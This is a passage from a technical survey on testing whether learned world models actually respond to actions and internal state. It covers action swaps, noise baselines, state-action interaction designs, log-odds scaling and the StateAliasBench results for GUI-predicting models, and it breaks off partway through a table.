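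The response ratio's denominator, the true gap, can be close to zero, and a few tiny denominators can dominate a mean. Subramanian therefore excludes pairs whose true gap is below $10^{-8}$ and reports medians. For one trained model, the exclusion removed 1,273 of 3,000 pairs. The remaining pairs had larger differences between the actions, so the median ratio describes a selected set of stronger interventions.

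### What an untrained model would score

A randomly initialised network is a useful baseline because its output gap is usually above zero. Random weights mix the action into the output along with the other inputs, so changing the action changes the prediction even though the network has learned nothing. A trained model's output gap is therefore informative only if it differs from that of an untrained copy after both are normalised for scale. An untrained network's error gap, however, should average about zero over several random initialisations when the alternatives are shuffled actions, because no training has made its predictions more accurate with the recorded action.

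A model with no action input has a gap of exactly zero. Comparing its accuracy with that of an action-conditioned model is a different experiment, as Subramanian notes, because the two models were trained separately and may differ for other reasons.

A forecaster that can't see the actions is also a useful baseline when some futures are easier to predict than others. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) splits the history of a simulated company into three branches with different management decisions. For each model, it measures how much closer the prediction is to its own branch's outcome than to the other branches' outcomes. It then subtracts the same margin for a forecaster that does not know the branch, because some of the margin could come from where the three outcomes lie relative to one another. The paper's own method scored +0.024, a fine-tuned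 time-series model scored 0.000, and two simpler language-model methods scored −0.040 and −0.036.

### Noise in the model and in the world

If a model samples its two predictions with independent noise, the expected output gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert p - p' \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar p' \rVert^2 + v + v'$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar p'$ are the average predictions and $v$ and $v'$ are their total variances. Suppose the model of the ball adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its predictions of +0.1 and −0.1. Running the same action twice gives an expected gap of 0.50, and swapping the action gives 0.54. Only the difference between these, 0.04, comes from the action. The experimenter has to measure the 0.50 by running the same action repeatedly. Equal noise under both actions cancels out of the average error gap, but it still makes individual measurements less precise.

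This noise floor varies a lot between models. *StrideWorld* (2026) gave interactive video models the same movement command from the same view with three random seeds. The relative standard deviation of the distance moved was 2.5% for one model and 77.0% for another. A difference between two single videos would therefore be informative for the first model but of very little use for the second.

Using the same noise for both actions often takes less computation than averaging many samples. A diffusion model makes a video by transforming random noise. *StressDream* (2026) describes a deterministic version of this process, in which the starting noise and the inputs determine the output. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) holds the noise fixed while varying a car's steering across its usual range in 40 driving scenes. The predicted scene shifted detectably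 in only 18 of them, each time in the correct direction. In the other 22, the model may not have responded, or its response may have been too small to detect.

The true outcomes can also be noisy, which inflates the denominator of the response ratio. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) replays a simulated fire with and without an agent's attempt to suppress it. On 32 saved moments, the variance of the estimated effect was 934 times larger when the two replays used independent random draws than when they shared the same draws. With independent draws, 46.9% of the estimates were below zero, compared with none with shared draws.

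Two simulations that share a random seed can still fall out of alignment, because an action can change how many random numbers the simulator uses, and every later draw then differs. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark based on a strategy game, checks for this with placebo edits that should have no effect of their own. The average divergence was 0.116 after a placebo edit and 0.259 after a change of seed, although these averages come from different sets of cases.

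Noise also affects attempts to link the gap to planning. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), the success rate of an unmodified model on a cube-moving task ranged from 58% to 84% across evaluation seeds. The largest effect of any intervention in the study was 4.9 percentage points. The paper recommends evaluating every model on the same several seeds.

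### Counting episodes instead of steps

One episode can supply dozens of swaps, but they share the same objects, lighting and behaviour, so treating them as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

The usual correction is to resample whole episodes. Subramanian calculates the average gap within each episode, draws 200 episodes at random with replacement, and averages their gaps. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how much the result would vary with a different set of episodes. Hristov and colleagues also resample by episode, and *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* runs its significance tests at the company level. None of these methods measures variation between training runs, which requires retraining the model with different seeds.

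### Minecraft futures that hardly depend on the controls

Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ActSWM*, used zero actions to test whether a model's long predictions depend on the player's controls. They gave recorded Minecraft play to several versions of LeWorldModel and had each predict 32 steps ahead, with each step covering four game frames. One rollout used the player's recorded actions, and the other replaced every future action with zeros. They compared both with the encoded real future using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their gap is an error gap, calculated as the similarity under the recorded actions minus the similarity under zeros, so a positive value means the recorded actions helped.

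| Model | Recorded actions | Zero actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 3 past frames | 0.239 | 0.244 | −0.005 |
| LeWorldModel, 32 past frames | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| LeWorldModel, 32 past frames, trained on rollouts | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.002 |
| ActSWM | 0.923 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

More context and training on longer predictions raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.972 and left the gap near zero. Gan and colleagues call this context collapse. The model extrapolates from the frames it has seen, and the actions make little difference.

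Two predictions can be equally similar to the real future and still differ from each other, because two vectors can be equally far from a target in different directions. This may be the case in the row with 3 past frames. The predictions in the row at 0.97 can differ much less, because two vectors with similarities of 0.972 and 0.970 to the same target must have a similarity of at least 0.88 to each other. These figures are averages over many windows, so the bound is only a guide, but it supports the conclusion that the two predicted futures were close.

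ActSWM's large gap should be read more cautiously. Its training penalises the model whenever the predictions under recorded and zero actions have a similarity above 0.7, so the evaluation measures the same contrast that training enlarged. The experiment also has no record of what would have happened if the player had done nothing, so a model could produce the gap by predicting something unrelated to standing still under the zero action.

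The planning results are better evidence that the change was useful. With the same planner and 20 attempts at each task, successes rose from 10 to 19 at mining stone, from 11 to 17 at building a pillar, and from 19 to 20 at placing a torch. Gan and colleagues also tested whether actions could be recovered from other games, by searching for action sequences whose predicted future matched a real frame. The results were mixed. The share of pressed keys that the search recovered rose from 5.0% to 76.1% in Grand Theft Auto V but fell from 57.6% to 26.9% in Apex Legends. ActSWM had a larger gap between the searched actions and random ones than LeWorldModel in both games, so a larger gap did not guarantee that the right actions produced the match.

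### Swapping a robot's actions within a task

*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger swap test on a robot model. A control policy proposes up to 50 actions at a time. A predictor estimates how the policy would encode the scene after 5, 10 or more of those actions, and a second component uses the estimates to set how many actions the robot executes before looking again.

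For the test, they kept the starting situation and the recorded future fixed and replaced the executed actions with a sequence from another episode of the same task. Using the same task matters because a model could otherwise get a large gap just by recognising that the actions belonged to a different job. They compared 36,843 pairs from 960 held-out episodes in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The gap is the cosine distance to the recorded future under the substituted actions minus the distance under the executed ones:

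| Actions ahead | Pairs | Mean gap | Executed actions predict better | Gap of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,276 | 0.163 | 89.3% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 6,367 | 0.329 | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| 30 | 3,160 | 0.554 | 95.2% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 546 | 0.579 | 95.2% | 84.6% |

Across all ten horizons, the executed actions gave the better prediction in 89.3 to 95.2% of pairs, which is strong evidence that the predictor uses the actions. Even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because two different action sequences can lead to almost the same scene, especially after only five actions.

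As with ActSWM, training had already rewarded the behaviour that the test measures. One of the training losses requires the executed actions to beat a substituted sequence from the same task by a margin of 0.1. The preference generalises to held-out episodes, but ordinary prediction training might not have produced it. Kim and colleagues also weight every pair equally, so long episodes count more than short ones, and the table gives no intervals based on episodes.

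The average similarity to the recorded future was 0.940 with the executed actions, 0.530 with substituted ones, 0.482 with reversed ones and 0.410 with zeros. Zeros did the most damage here, whereas removing the actions did the least in *UWM-JEPA*, so neither ranking holds in general.

The predictor in this test also starts each proposal with an empty recurrent vector, so it has no memory of earlier observations. It still passes at every horizon.

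### Pairs of videos that should differ

Many video models take instructions as text and produce no encoded future to compare. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) test such models by comparing the generated videos. They wrote 319 pairs of prompts, each starting from a real frame of driving or robot footage. The prompts in a pair differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates gently or hard, and neither prompt states the result. Nine models each made one video per prompt.

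A vision-language model judged each video on whether it followed its prompt, obeyed physics and kept the scene stable. It then judged each pair on the same three points, and on whether the two endings differed in the right way. Its decisions matched human labels 82.3% of the time, close to the 84.0% agreement between humans.

The best model, Grok Imagine, passed 51.7% of the paired checks, and the four open-source models averaged about 28%. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the largest drop on physics, from 64.4% for single videos to 12.2% for pairs. Some drop is unavoidable because both videos in a pair must pass. But if each video passed independently with probability 64.4%, both would pass about 41% of the time, far more often than the observed 12.2%.

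The most relevant pairs are the 314, across all nine models, in which both videos passed every individual check. Of these, 13.1% failed the paired physics check and 8.3%, or about 26 pairs, failed the outcome check. In such a pair, a gently braking car and a hard-braking car might both look realistic but stop in the same distance. A reviewer watching the videos one at a time would miss this problem. But these cases account for only a small part of the low paired scores, because most failures occurred in pairs where at least one video already had a visible fault.

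Two features of the design limit what it can show about actions. Three of the six physical variables describe the surroundings, such as the friction of a road, so changing them does not swap the action. For the three that describe actions, the two endings differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs for force, 30.9% for position and 15.3% for timing. Cai and colleagues also made only one video per prompt, so they could not measure how much videos from the same prompt differ. A model with noisy output could therefore pass some outcome checks by luck, and a model that usually responds correctly could fail some.

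## Telling use of the state apart from use of the action

An action swap gives the model the same internal state both times, so a model with no memory, like the robot predictor of Kim, Lee and colleagues, can pass. To test whether a prediction depends on the state as well as the action, the experimenter has to change the state too.

### Two states and two actions

Suppose an agent stands in front of a closed door. Earlier it either picked up a key or walked past it. The key is in the agent's bag, so the current observation is the same in both cases, and only the internal state records whether the agent has it. The agent can push the door or wait. If it has the key and pushes, the door opens with probability 0.9. Otherwise the door stays closed. (The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small environment for training agents, sets a similar task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching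 a goal.)

The two-by-two design keeps the observation $o$ fixed and collects four predictions, one for each combination of a state, $z$ (key) or $z'$ (no key), with an action, $a$ (push) or $a'$ (wait). Three kinds of difference follow from them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{action gap in state } z:\quad & A(z) = g(o,z,a) - g(o,z,a') \\
\text{state gap under action } a:\quad & S(a) = g(o,z,a) - g(o,z',a) \\
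\text{state-action interaction}:\quad & I = A(z) - A(z') = S(a) - S(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

The interaction is how much the effect of pushing changes when the state changes. Epidemiologists use the same combination of four numbers. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by 0.0084 in people without asbestos exposure and by 0.0383 in people with it, so the interaction is the difference, 0.0299.

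Here are four models of the door, with the predicted probability that it opens:

| Model | Key, push | No key, push | Key, wait | No key, wait | Average action gap | State gap under push | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores memory | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B, correct | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C, ignores the action | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
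| D, key reversed | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If the agent has the key half the time, 45% of pushes open the door, so Model A's 0.45 is the best prediction possible from the observation and the action alone. Model A has the same average action gap as the correct model, and only a comparison between states distinguishes them. Squaring the gaps before averaging, as the output gap does, would give Model B about 0.41 and Model A about 0.20. But a memoryless model that predicted 0.64 for every push would also score about 0.41, so the higher score is not evidence of memory.

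If a model ignores either the state or the action, the four predictions cancel in pairs and the interaction is zero. A nonzero interaction, once noise is accounted for, therefore shows that the prediction depends on both. A zero interaction does not show whether the model uses its state. Models A and C both have zero interaction, although A ignores its memory and C relies on it entirely, so the state gap is needed to distinguish them.

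Model D uses both inputs but gets the key's effect backwards. To detect this, the experimenter has to compare the model's interaction to the true interaction, computed with the same formula from the environment's true outcomes. The two can match exactly even when the model's predictions are wrong. A model that predicts 1.0 for pushing with the key, 0.1 for pushing without it and 0 for waiting has the correct interaction of 0.9, although both of its push predictions are 0.1 too high.

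The experimenter should always subtract "no key" from "key", because a random order makes the signs cancel in an average. For images and vectors, the experimenter has to subtract one action gap from the other before measuring length. Suppose a button toggles a lamp in the next room, and the agent will see the lamp at the next step. Pressing the button changes the predicted chance of seeing the lamp lit by +1 in one state and −1 in the other. The two gaps have equal length, so subtracting their lengths gives 0, although the interaction has size 2. If each prediction has independent noise with variance $v$, an action gap has variance $2v$ and the interaction has variance $4v$, which is a good reason to use the same random numbers for all four predictions.

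### Keeping the observation the same

Now suppose the agent carries the key visibly in its hand. A model without memory can predict 0.9 for a push when the key is visible and 0 when it isn't. It reproduces all four of Model B's predictions, including the interaction of 0.9, using the image instead of memory.

The clue may be something less obvious than a visible key, such as location. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key. During training it always starts near the key, collects it and walks to the door, so it always has the key when it is well along the corridor. An agent can learn to go by location alone. If it then starts an episode beside the door, it tries to open the door without the key. Suau studies agents that choose actions, but a predictive model trained on the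 same episodes could learn the same shortcut. Comparing its predictions at the two ends of the corridor would then test its use of location, even though the comparison appears to test memory.

The same caution applies to comparing action gaps across situations, such as the variation in sensitivity that *AnyGoal* found. This variation is an interaction in a broad sense, since the effect of changing the action depends on where the agent is. But those situations can also look different, so a model with no memory could show the same pattern.

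Disturbing the encoding of the current observation doesn't produce a state gap either. Subramanian disturbs it by a matched amount to rule out that the predictor barely responds to anything. That model has no memory, so the result concerns how it uses the current image.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) shows how to hold the observation fixed in practice. It tests robot policies, which output actions instead of predictions, but the same procedure works for predictive models. In one task, a robot takes a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same tray. The researchers construct two histories that start with the block in different trays but end in the same scene, with both trays empty. They check that every input except memory is identical, including the images, joint positions, instruction, most recent actions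 and clocks. They discard any pair that fails this check and do not replace a pair after seeing what the robot did. They then generate an action from each memory, using the same random seed.

Changing the memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. The robot moved the block towards the correct tray in 72.9% of decisions, but it did so with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In a second task, the robot had to swap two blocks using a spare tray. Changing the memory changed its movement in all 24 pairs, but it headed for the same tray with either memory, so it was correct exactly half the time. The state gap is therefore positive if the output is the arm's exact path and zero if the output is the choice of tray. Similarly, a difference somewhere in a predictive model's image may have nothing to do with the door.

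*PACE-WM* (2026) applies a state swap to a world model. It takes 25 pairs of moments from a simulated arm that look alike but have different velocities, and exchanges the records of past actions within each pair. The score is how often the predicted encoding is closer to the moment's own real future than to the other moment's. With the action record removed, the score after 25 steps was 50.00%, which is what a model gets if it makes the same prediction for both moments, because that prediction can be closer to only one of the two futures. A noisy record gave 92.67% and a record with missing actions gave 87.56%, so the model uses the record. The images in each pair weren't identical, but the 50% score suggests that any visible differences didn't help. The test doesn't combine the swap with a change of future action, so it measures a state gap but not the interaction.

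In a leaky model, as Gao and colleagues define it, the full history must also stay fixed, or the state gap may come through the bypass. Changing only the written state avoids this, but gives the model a state that contradicts its history. Swapping or editing states can create the same contradiction.

### Choosing actions that separate the states

Waiting at the door and turning around each lead to the same outcome with or without the key. An experimenter who compared only these two actions would find that the state gap and the interaction are both zero for both Model A and Model B, and might conclude that Model B ignores its memory. At least one of the actions must lead to different outcomes in the two states, and the other should separate the states less, or differently. For example, pushing with the left hand and pushing with the right would each give Model B a state gap of 0.9, so the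 interaction would be zero.

Sometimes no single action can tell two states apart. A phone user who has moved a file may have to open the file manager and then the Documents folder before the screen shows that it has moved. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) addresses this problem for systems with a finite number of states, using a concept from formal language theory called the Myhill–Nerode boundary. For a given pair of states, the boundary consists of the shortest sequences that are possible from one state and impossible from the other. Many other sequences may be possible from both, and a model can handle those perfectly without telling the states apart. The paper's scores compare the true boundary with the one implied by the model, so handling many uninformative sequences correctly can't raise them.

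The paper also samples pairs of histories that lead to the same true state, for which the boundary should be empty. Such pairs make a good control for the door. If an agent carried the key past a window in one history and through a kitchen in the other, exchanging the two internal states should not change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues include this kind of control in the tray task, using two different detours for each starting tray. The robot chose correctly in 75.3% of decisions after one detour and 75.7% after the other, so its choice depended very little on the detour.

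Some benchmarks, such as the one in *The GUI Is Not the State*, hold the input and action fixed while changing the hidden state. Every case in these benchmarks needs an action whose outcome differs between the hidden states being compared.

### What cancels when actions are compared

Model C's zero interaction is an instance of a general result. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, call two models $F$ and $G$ equivalent if the difference between them does not depend on the action:

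$$F(s,a) - G(s,a) = b(s) \quad \text{for every } a$$

Here $s$ is the whole situation, which for the door means the observation and the internal state together. Equivalent models have the same action gaps because $b(s)$ cancels when the prediction for one action is subtracted from the prediction for the other. Conversely, suppose two models $F$ and $G$ have the same action gaps in every situation, and let $b(s) = F(s,a_0) - G(s,a_0)$ for any fixed reference action $a_0$. Changing the action from $a_0$ to $a$ changes both models' predictions by the same amount, so they still differ by $b(s)$ under $a$. Action gaps therefore determine a model up to a term that depends only on the situation.

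The interaction is a difference between two action gaps, so it also misses any term that depends only on the state. Model C has only such a term, predicting 0.45 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the agent does. Its action gaps and interaction are therefore all zero, as they are for a model that always predicts a closed door. A researcher with only those numbers couldn't tell the two models apart, although Model C relies on its memory at every step and the other ignores every input.

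For Model C this is a fault, but a correct model can also have a zero interaction. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a boat that chooses a heading in a hidden current. If the current is uniform, it carries the boat the same distance whatever the heading, and the outcome is a sum:

$$\text{position} = m(\text{heading}) + q(\text{current})$$

In the paper, the model has no advance information about the current. Suppose another model has inferred the current from earlier drift and stored it in its internal state. Its predictions should differ between currents, so its state gap should be large. But its interaction should be zero, because turning the boat moves the predicted position by the same amount in every current.

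In the paper's opposite case, a worn actuator multiplies each command by a fraction $w$. Raising the command from 1 to 3 then moves a fully working machine ($w = 1$) 2 units further, but a half-worn one ($w = 0.5$) only 1 unit further. A correct model whose state records the wear must therefore have a nonzero interaction.

The length of the prediction step also matters. When an action and a hidden factor act as separate, smooth forces, each alters the other's effect only by first changing the system's position or speed. The paper proves that their interaction is second-order in the step's duration, so halving a short step cuts the interaction to roughly a quarter. A one-step test on a physical system may therefore find almost no interaction even in a perfect model, while longer predictions make the interaction larger and easier to detect.

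Ordinary records aren't always enough to determine the correct interaction. In another example from the paper, a hidden number $U$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the outcome under one action is $U$. Under the other action, the outcome is $U$ in one possible world and $1 - U$ in a second. Records from the two worlds have identical statistics because each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both worlds. The choice of action never affects the outcome in the first world, but in the second its effect depends on $U$. If nobody can observe $U$, telling these worlds apart requires a simulator or an experiment that can repeat the same hidden value under both actions.

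In some tests the correct interaction is known to be zero, so any other value is an error. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) change something that affects the image but not the physics, such as a background pattern. An action should have the same predicted effect with either pattern, so during training they penalise the squared difference between the two predicted effects. On three simulated robot benchmarks, their full training method, which includes this penalty, made predicted effects 66% less sensitive to the pattern than those of a model trained on the same data without the paired comparisons. The pattern is part of the observation, so this interaction is between observation and action rather than state and action, but the arithmetic is the same.

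### Models trained on action differences

Some researchers cancel the state's contribution on purpose. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) uses simulator forks to train a JEPA on the difference between two encoded outcomes. Subtracting the outcomes removes what they share and leaves the response to the action. Adding 1,000 such pairs enlarges a dataset of two million steps by only 0.5%. Resani and Shi, who train on similar pairs, point out that the cancellation is exact only if the state's contribution is simply added, because a contribution that interacts with the rest of the situation stays in the difference.

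Chen and colleagues argue that an agent choosing between actions needs only these differences. They hid the dynamics of four simulated bodies among 64 dimensions of random drift that no action could influence. On a two-jointed arm, a model trained on differences picked the best of five actions 95.5% of the time, against 26.0% for a world model of the same size trained to predict everything. On a walking body, the hardest of the four, the model trained on differences did little better than the world model, at 31.3% against 29.9%. They acknowledge that the information this training discards may matter for other purposes, such as detecting anomalies or monitoring safety.

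The state gap can be meaningless for a model trained only on differences between actions. Chen and colleagues prove that such training allows any function of the situation to be added to all of the model's predictions, so the state gap might reflect only that function. Their own model removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average over actions from each prediction. Doing the same to Model B changes its predictions with the key from 0.9 and 0 to 0.45 and −0.45, and leaves its predictions without the key at 0. The state gap under waiting is now −0.45, although a key makes no difference to an agent that waits. The interaction is still 0.9.

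*DWM* (2026) uses a null action as the baseline instead. It splits each predicted change into a "world effect", which would occur if the agent did nothing, and an "action effect", the rest. With waiting as the null action, the world effect at the door is zero in both states, and the action effect is 0.9 with the key and 0 without it. The action effect therefore depends on the state as well as the action, and *DWM* acknowledges that it includes any interaction between the two parts.

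### Probability or log-odds

An interaction also depends on the scale of the predictions. Take a door with an unreliable lock, which opens with these probabilities:

| | Wait | Push | Effect of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.01 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| Key | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.45 |

The interaction is 0.36 on the probability scale. An outcome with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. Pushing multiplies the odds by 11 in both rows, and having the key multiplies them by 11 in both columns. So the two effects add on the log-odds scale, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and the interaction there is zero.

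A network produces this pattern if it adds a number for the key to a number for the push and converts the sum into a probability at the end. No component has to respond specifically to the combination of the two. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls such an interaction "mechanical" because it comes entirely from the nonlinear conversion to probabilities. It also describes interactions that arise when the overall scale of the scores varies between contexts. A world model could produce one just by being less confident after an unusual history, because all its action gaps would shrink together.

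Two factors can also add exactly on the probability scale but interact on the log-odds scale. VanderWeele and Knol give an example with risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10, where the interaction is zero on the probability scale and −0.56 on the log-odds scale. They also report that if both factors have an effect, there must be an interaction in risk differences, risk ratios or both. Finding an interaction on some scale in a world model therefore shows only that the prediction depends on both the state and the action. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines the absence of interaction separately for each scale.

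Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves order. Pushing raises Model B's prediction when the agent has the key and doesn't change it when the agent lacks the key, and no such rescaling can make those two effects equal. The lamp is a stronger case, because pressing the button has opposite effects in the two states. With the unreliable lock, pushing helps in both states but by different amounts, so whether there is an interaction depends on the scale.

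The right scale depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first and six in the second. Differences in probability also matter for a planner choosing actions to open the door, because it needs to compare how much each action raises the probability of success. Log-odds are better for testing whether the network combines the two inputs before its final conversion to probabilities, but they magnify differences between tiny probabilities. Predictions of 0.01 and 0.0001 for waiting differ by 4.6 on that scale, although both mean that the door will almost certainly stay shut.

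A JEPA has no probabilities, and its scale is whatever its encoder has learned. *Counterfactual World Models* offers a way to see how much this matters. It estimates what would have happened under another action by taking the encoded real outcome and adding the difference between the model's two predictions:

$$\hat{e}_{t+1}(a') = e_{t+1} + g(o,a') - g(o,a)$$

The estimate is exact if the action and the hidden disturbance don't interact and the predicted difference is right. On four simulators, this method explained 73 to 94% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes when it used image encodings, and 86 to 96% when the researchers first converted the encodings into physical quantities such as positions and joint angles. Errors in the learned models partly explain why both figures fall below 100%, but the paper explains that the interaction can also be much smaller in physical coordinates.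 An interaction measured between a JEPA's vectors may therefore come partly from the encoder's nonlinearity, and repeating the calculation on decoded positions is a useful check.

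## Tests with the same input and action but different hidden states

The two-by-two design requires researchers to control the model's internal state, but many models have none. Researchers can change the environment's hidden state instead. They arrange two situations that look the same, take the same action in both, and check whether the model predicts both outcomes correctly.

### State aliasing and strict pairs

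*The GUI Is Not the State* defines state aliasing in terms of histories. Let $P_h^a$ be the distribution of the next observation when someone takes action $a$ after history $h$. Two histories $h^A$ and $h^B$ are aliased if they end in the same observation but

$$P_{h^A}^a \neq P_{h^B}^a \quad \text{for at least one action } a$$

According to the paper, the problem goes back to reinforcement learning research in the early 1990s, when researchers called it perceptual aliasing.

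Nobody can measure these full distributions in a real app, so the paper's benchmark, StateAliasBench, uses strict pairs. A strict pair is two runs of real Android apps, called branches. The branches reach the same visible screen and take the same next action, but they differ in hidden state and lead to different outcomes. For example, someone copies different text in each branch and then opens the same blank note, so pasting inserts different text in each.

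### How much a model loses by seeing only the screen

A model that receives only the screen and the action must make the same prediction $q$ in both branches. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be how often each branch occurs, let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the true distributions of the next observation, and let $M = \pi_A P_A + \pi_B P_B$ be their average. Under log loss, the model's average loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor that knows the branch by

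$$\sum_{b \in \{A,B\}} \pi_b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b \Vert q) \;=\; \sum_{b \in \{A,B\}} \pi_b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b \Vert M) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \Vert q)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = M$. The other term on the right, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is therefore the smallest excess loss that any such model can achieve. It is positive whenever the two distributions differ. A bigger network or more training can't reduce it, because the missing information is not in the input.

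Suppose the two branches are equally likely and lead to different outcomes with certainty. The best shared prediction gives each outcome a probability of ½, for a loss of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A predictor given the branch would have no loss, so the bound is one bit. The bound is lower if the branches are unequally likely, falling to 0.47 bits for a split of 90% to 10%. It is also lower if the outcomes are uncertain. For the door that opens with probability 0.9 with the key and never without it, the bound is 0.76 bits if the agent has the key half the time.

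These figures cover only the aliased moments, so the loss can barely affect an average over a recording where such moments are rare. StateAliasBench avoids this because every case in it is aliased.

### How StateAliasBench works

The benchmark has 25 templates and 800 pairs, with 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state:

| Hidden state | Templates | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 9 | One branch confirms a file move and the other cancels it. Both then search for the file. |
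| Clipboard | 5 | Each branch copies a different text. Both paste into a blank note. |
| Order of a list | 5 | Each branch queues the same songs in a different order. Both open the queue. |
| Timers | 6 | One timer keeps running and the other stays paused. Both branches wait, then open the notifications. |

Some templates block obvious shortcuts. In one, the user copies only the target file in the first branch and only a decoy in the second, so a model that tracks only whether a copy took place can't distinguish the two branches. In another, the user edits the source text after copying it, so the clipboard no longer matches the text last seen on that page.

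The researchers compared everything sent to the model, including the instructions and the processed image, and found it identical across the two branches in all 800 pairs. They took the hidden states and outcomes from the phone's records. They also replayed one pair from each template three times per branch, and all 150 runs produced the expected outcome, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between branches.

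The tests used two existing models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, without further training. Both models predict the next screen by writing its HTML code. An automatic scorer renders the code and extracts the relevant outcome, such as the pasted text. BranchExact is the percentage of branches predicted correctly. PairCorrect is the percentage of pairs in which both branches are correct.

The researchers varied what the models received in addition to the screen and action. In the raw-history condition, they supplied all earlier screens and actions. In the true-state condition, they supplied the hidden state from the phone's records. For the recovered state, a separate model with 2 billion parameters inferred it from the history. They also tried four specialist versions of that model, one for each kind of state. Each cell gives Code2World's score, then gWorld's:

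| PairCorrect, % | Files | Clipboard | Order | Timers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Raw history | 2.0 / 14.0 | 51.0 / 46.0 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 13.3 / 15.4 |
| True state | 85.0 / 93.0 | 100 / 98.0 | 84.0 / 84.5 | 95.0 / 100 | 91.0 / 93.9 |
| Recovered, specialists | 78.5 / 85.5 | 89.5 / 87.5 | 73.5 / 72.5 | 84.0 / 88.5 | 81.4 / 83.5 |
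| Recovered, single model | 80.0 / 84.0 | 85.0 / 84.0 | 71.5 / 68.0 | 81.0 / 86.5 | 79.4 / 80.6 |

| BranchExact, % | Files | Clipboard | Order | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 29.00 / 42.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15.75 |
| Raw history | 12.00 / 45.75 | 58.75 / 59.50 | 5.25 / 10.50 | 0 / 1.00 |
| True state | 92.50 / 96.50 | 100 / 99.00 | 90.75 / 90.50 | 97.50 / 100 |
| Recovered, specialists | 88.25 / 92.00 | 94.75 / 93.75 | 83.75 / 83.25 | 90.00 / 92.50 |
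| Recovered, single model | 86.75 / 88.50 | 89.00 / 88.50 | 81.50 / 79.50 | 85.75 / 88.50 |

### Why the zero is uninformative and the raw history is not

The 0% score with the screen alone follows from the test's design. A model that gives the same output for the same input can match at most one of the two different outcomes in a pair, so it gets no pair right and its BranchExact score can't exceed 50%. A model that samples its output at random could get at most 25% of pairs right on average. The zeros confirm that the researchers matched the pairs properly, but they aren't evidence of anything specific to Code2World or gWorld.

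The raw-history scores are more informative because those inputs differ between branches. The paper splits excess loss into two parts, one from missing information and one from failure to use the inputs. The complete history has no missing information, so any excess loss comes from failure to use it. PairCorrect doesn't measure log loss, so the scores in the table can't be split this way, but the distinction still shows which cause is responsible. Code2World and gWorld had enough information in the raw history but got only about 13% and 15% of pairs right.

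The information was also recoverable in practice, since the 2-billion-parameter model recovered the exact hidden state of both branches from the same histories in 84.9% of pairs. However, that model had trained on 2,538 examples of this task, while gWorld was designed to predict from a single screen. The low scores therefore show that these two models, as trained, make little use of a long history, though they might learn to with training.

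The clipboard was the exception, with about half the pairs correct, perhaps because the model only has to find the copied text and repeat it, whereas a timer requires arithmetic on times scattered through the history. For Code2World, adding the history reduced BranchExact on files from 29% to 12%, so the extra screens can also make predictions less accurate.

### What the model receives along with the state

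For the last three rows of each table, a fixed program first works out what the action will do in the current state, then writes the result into the request as a description of the next screen. The high scores in those rows therefore don't show that the models can use a state once they have one.

Suppose a timer has 300 seconds left and the action is to wait for 360 seconds. The program calculates that the timer has gone off and sends the model a request to draw a notification that reads "Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop". Because the timer requests describe the screen and leave out the state, a correct answer is evidence that the model follows text, but not that it can combine a state with an action.

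For files and timers, the paper adds the parts of this request in stages, using states recovered by the specialists. These are the PairCorrect scores, again with Code2World first:

| Request contains | Files | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| State alone | 1.0 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |
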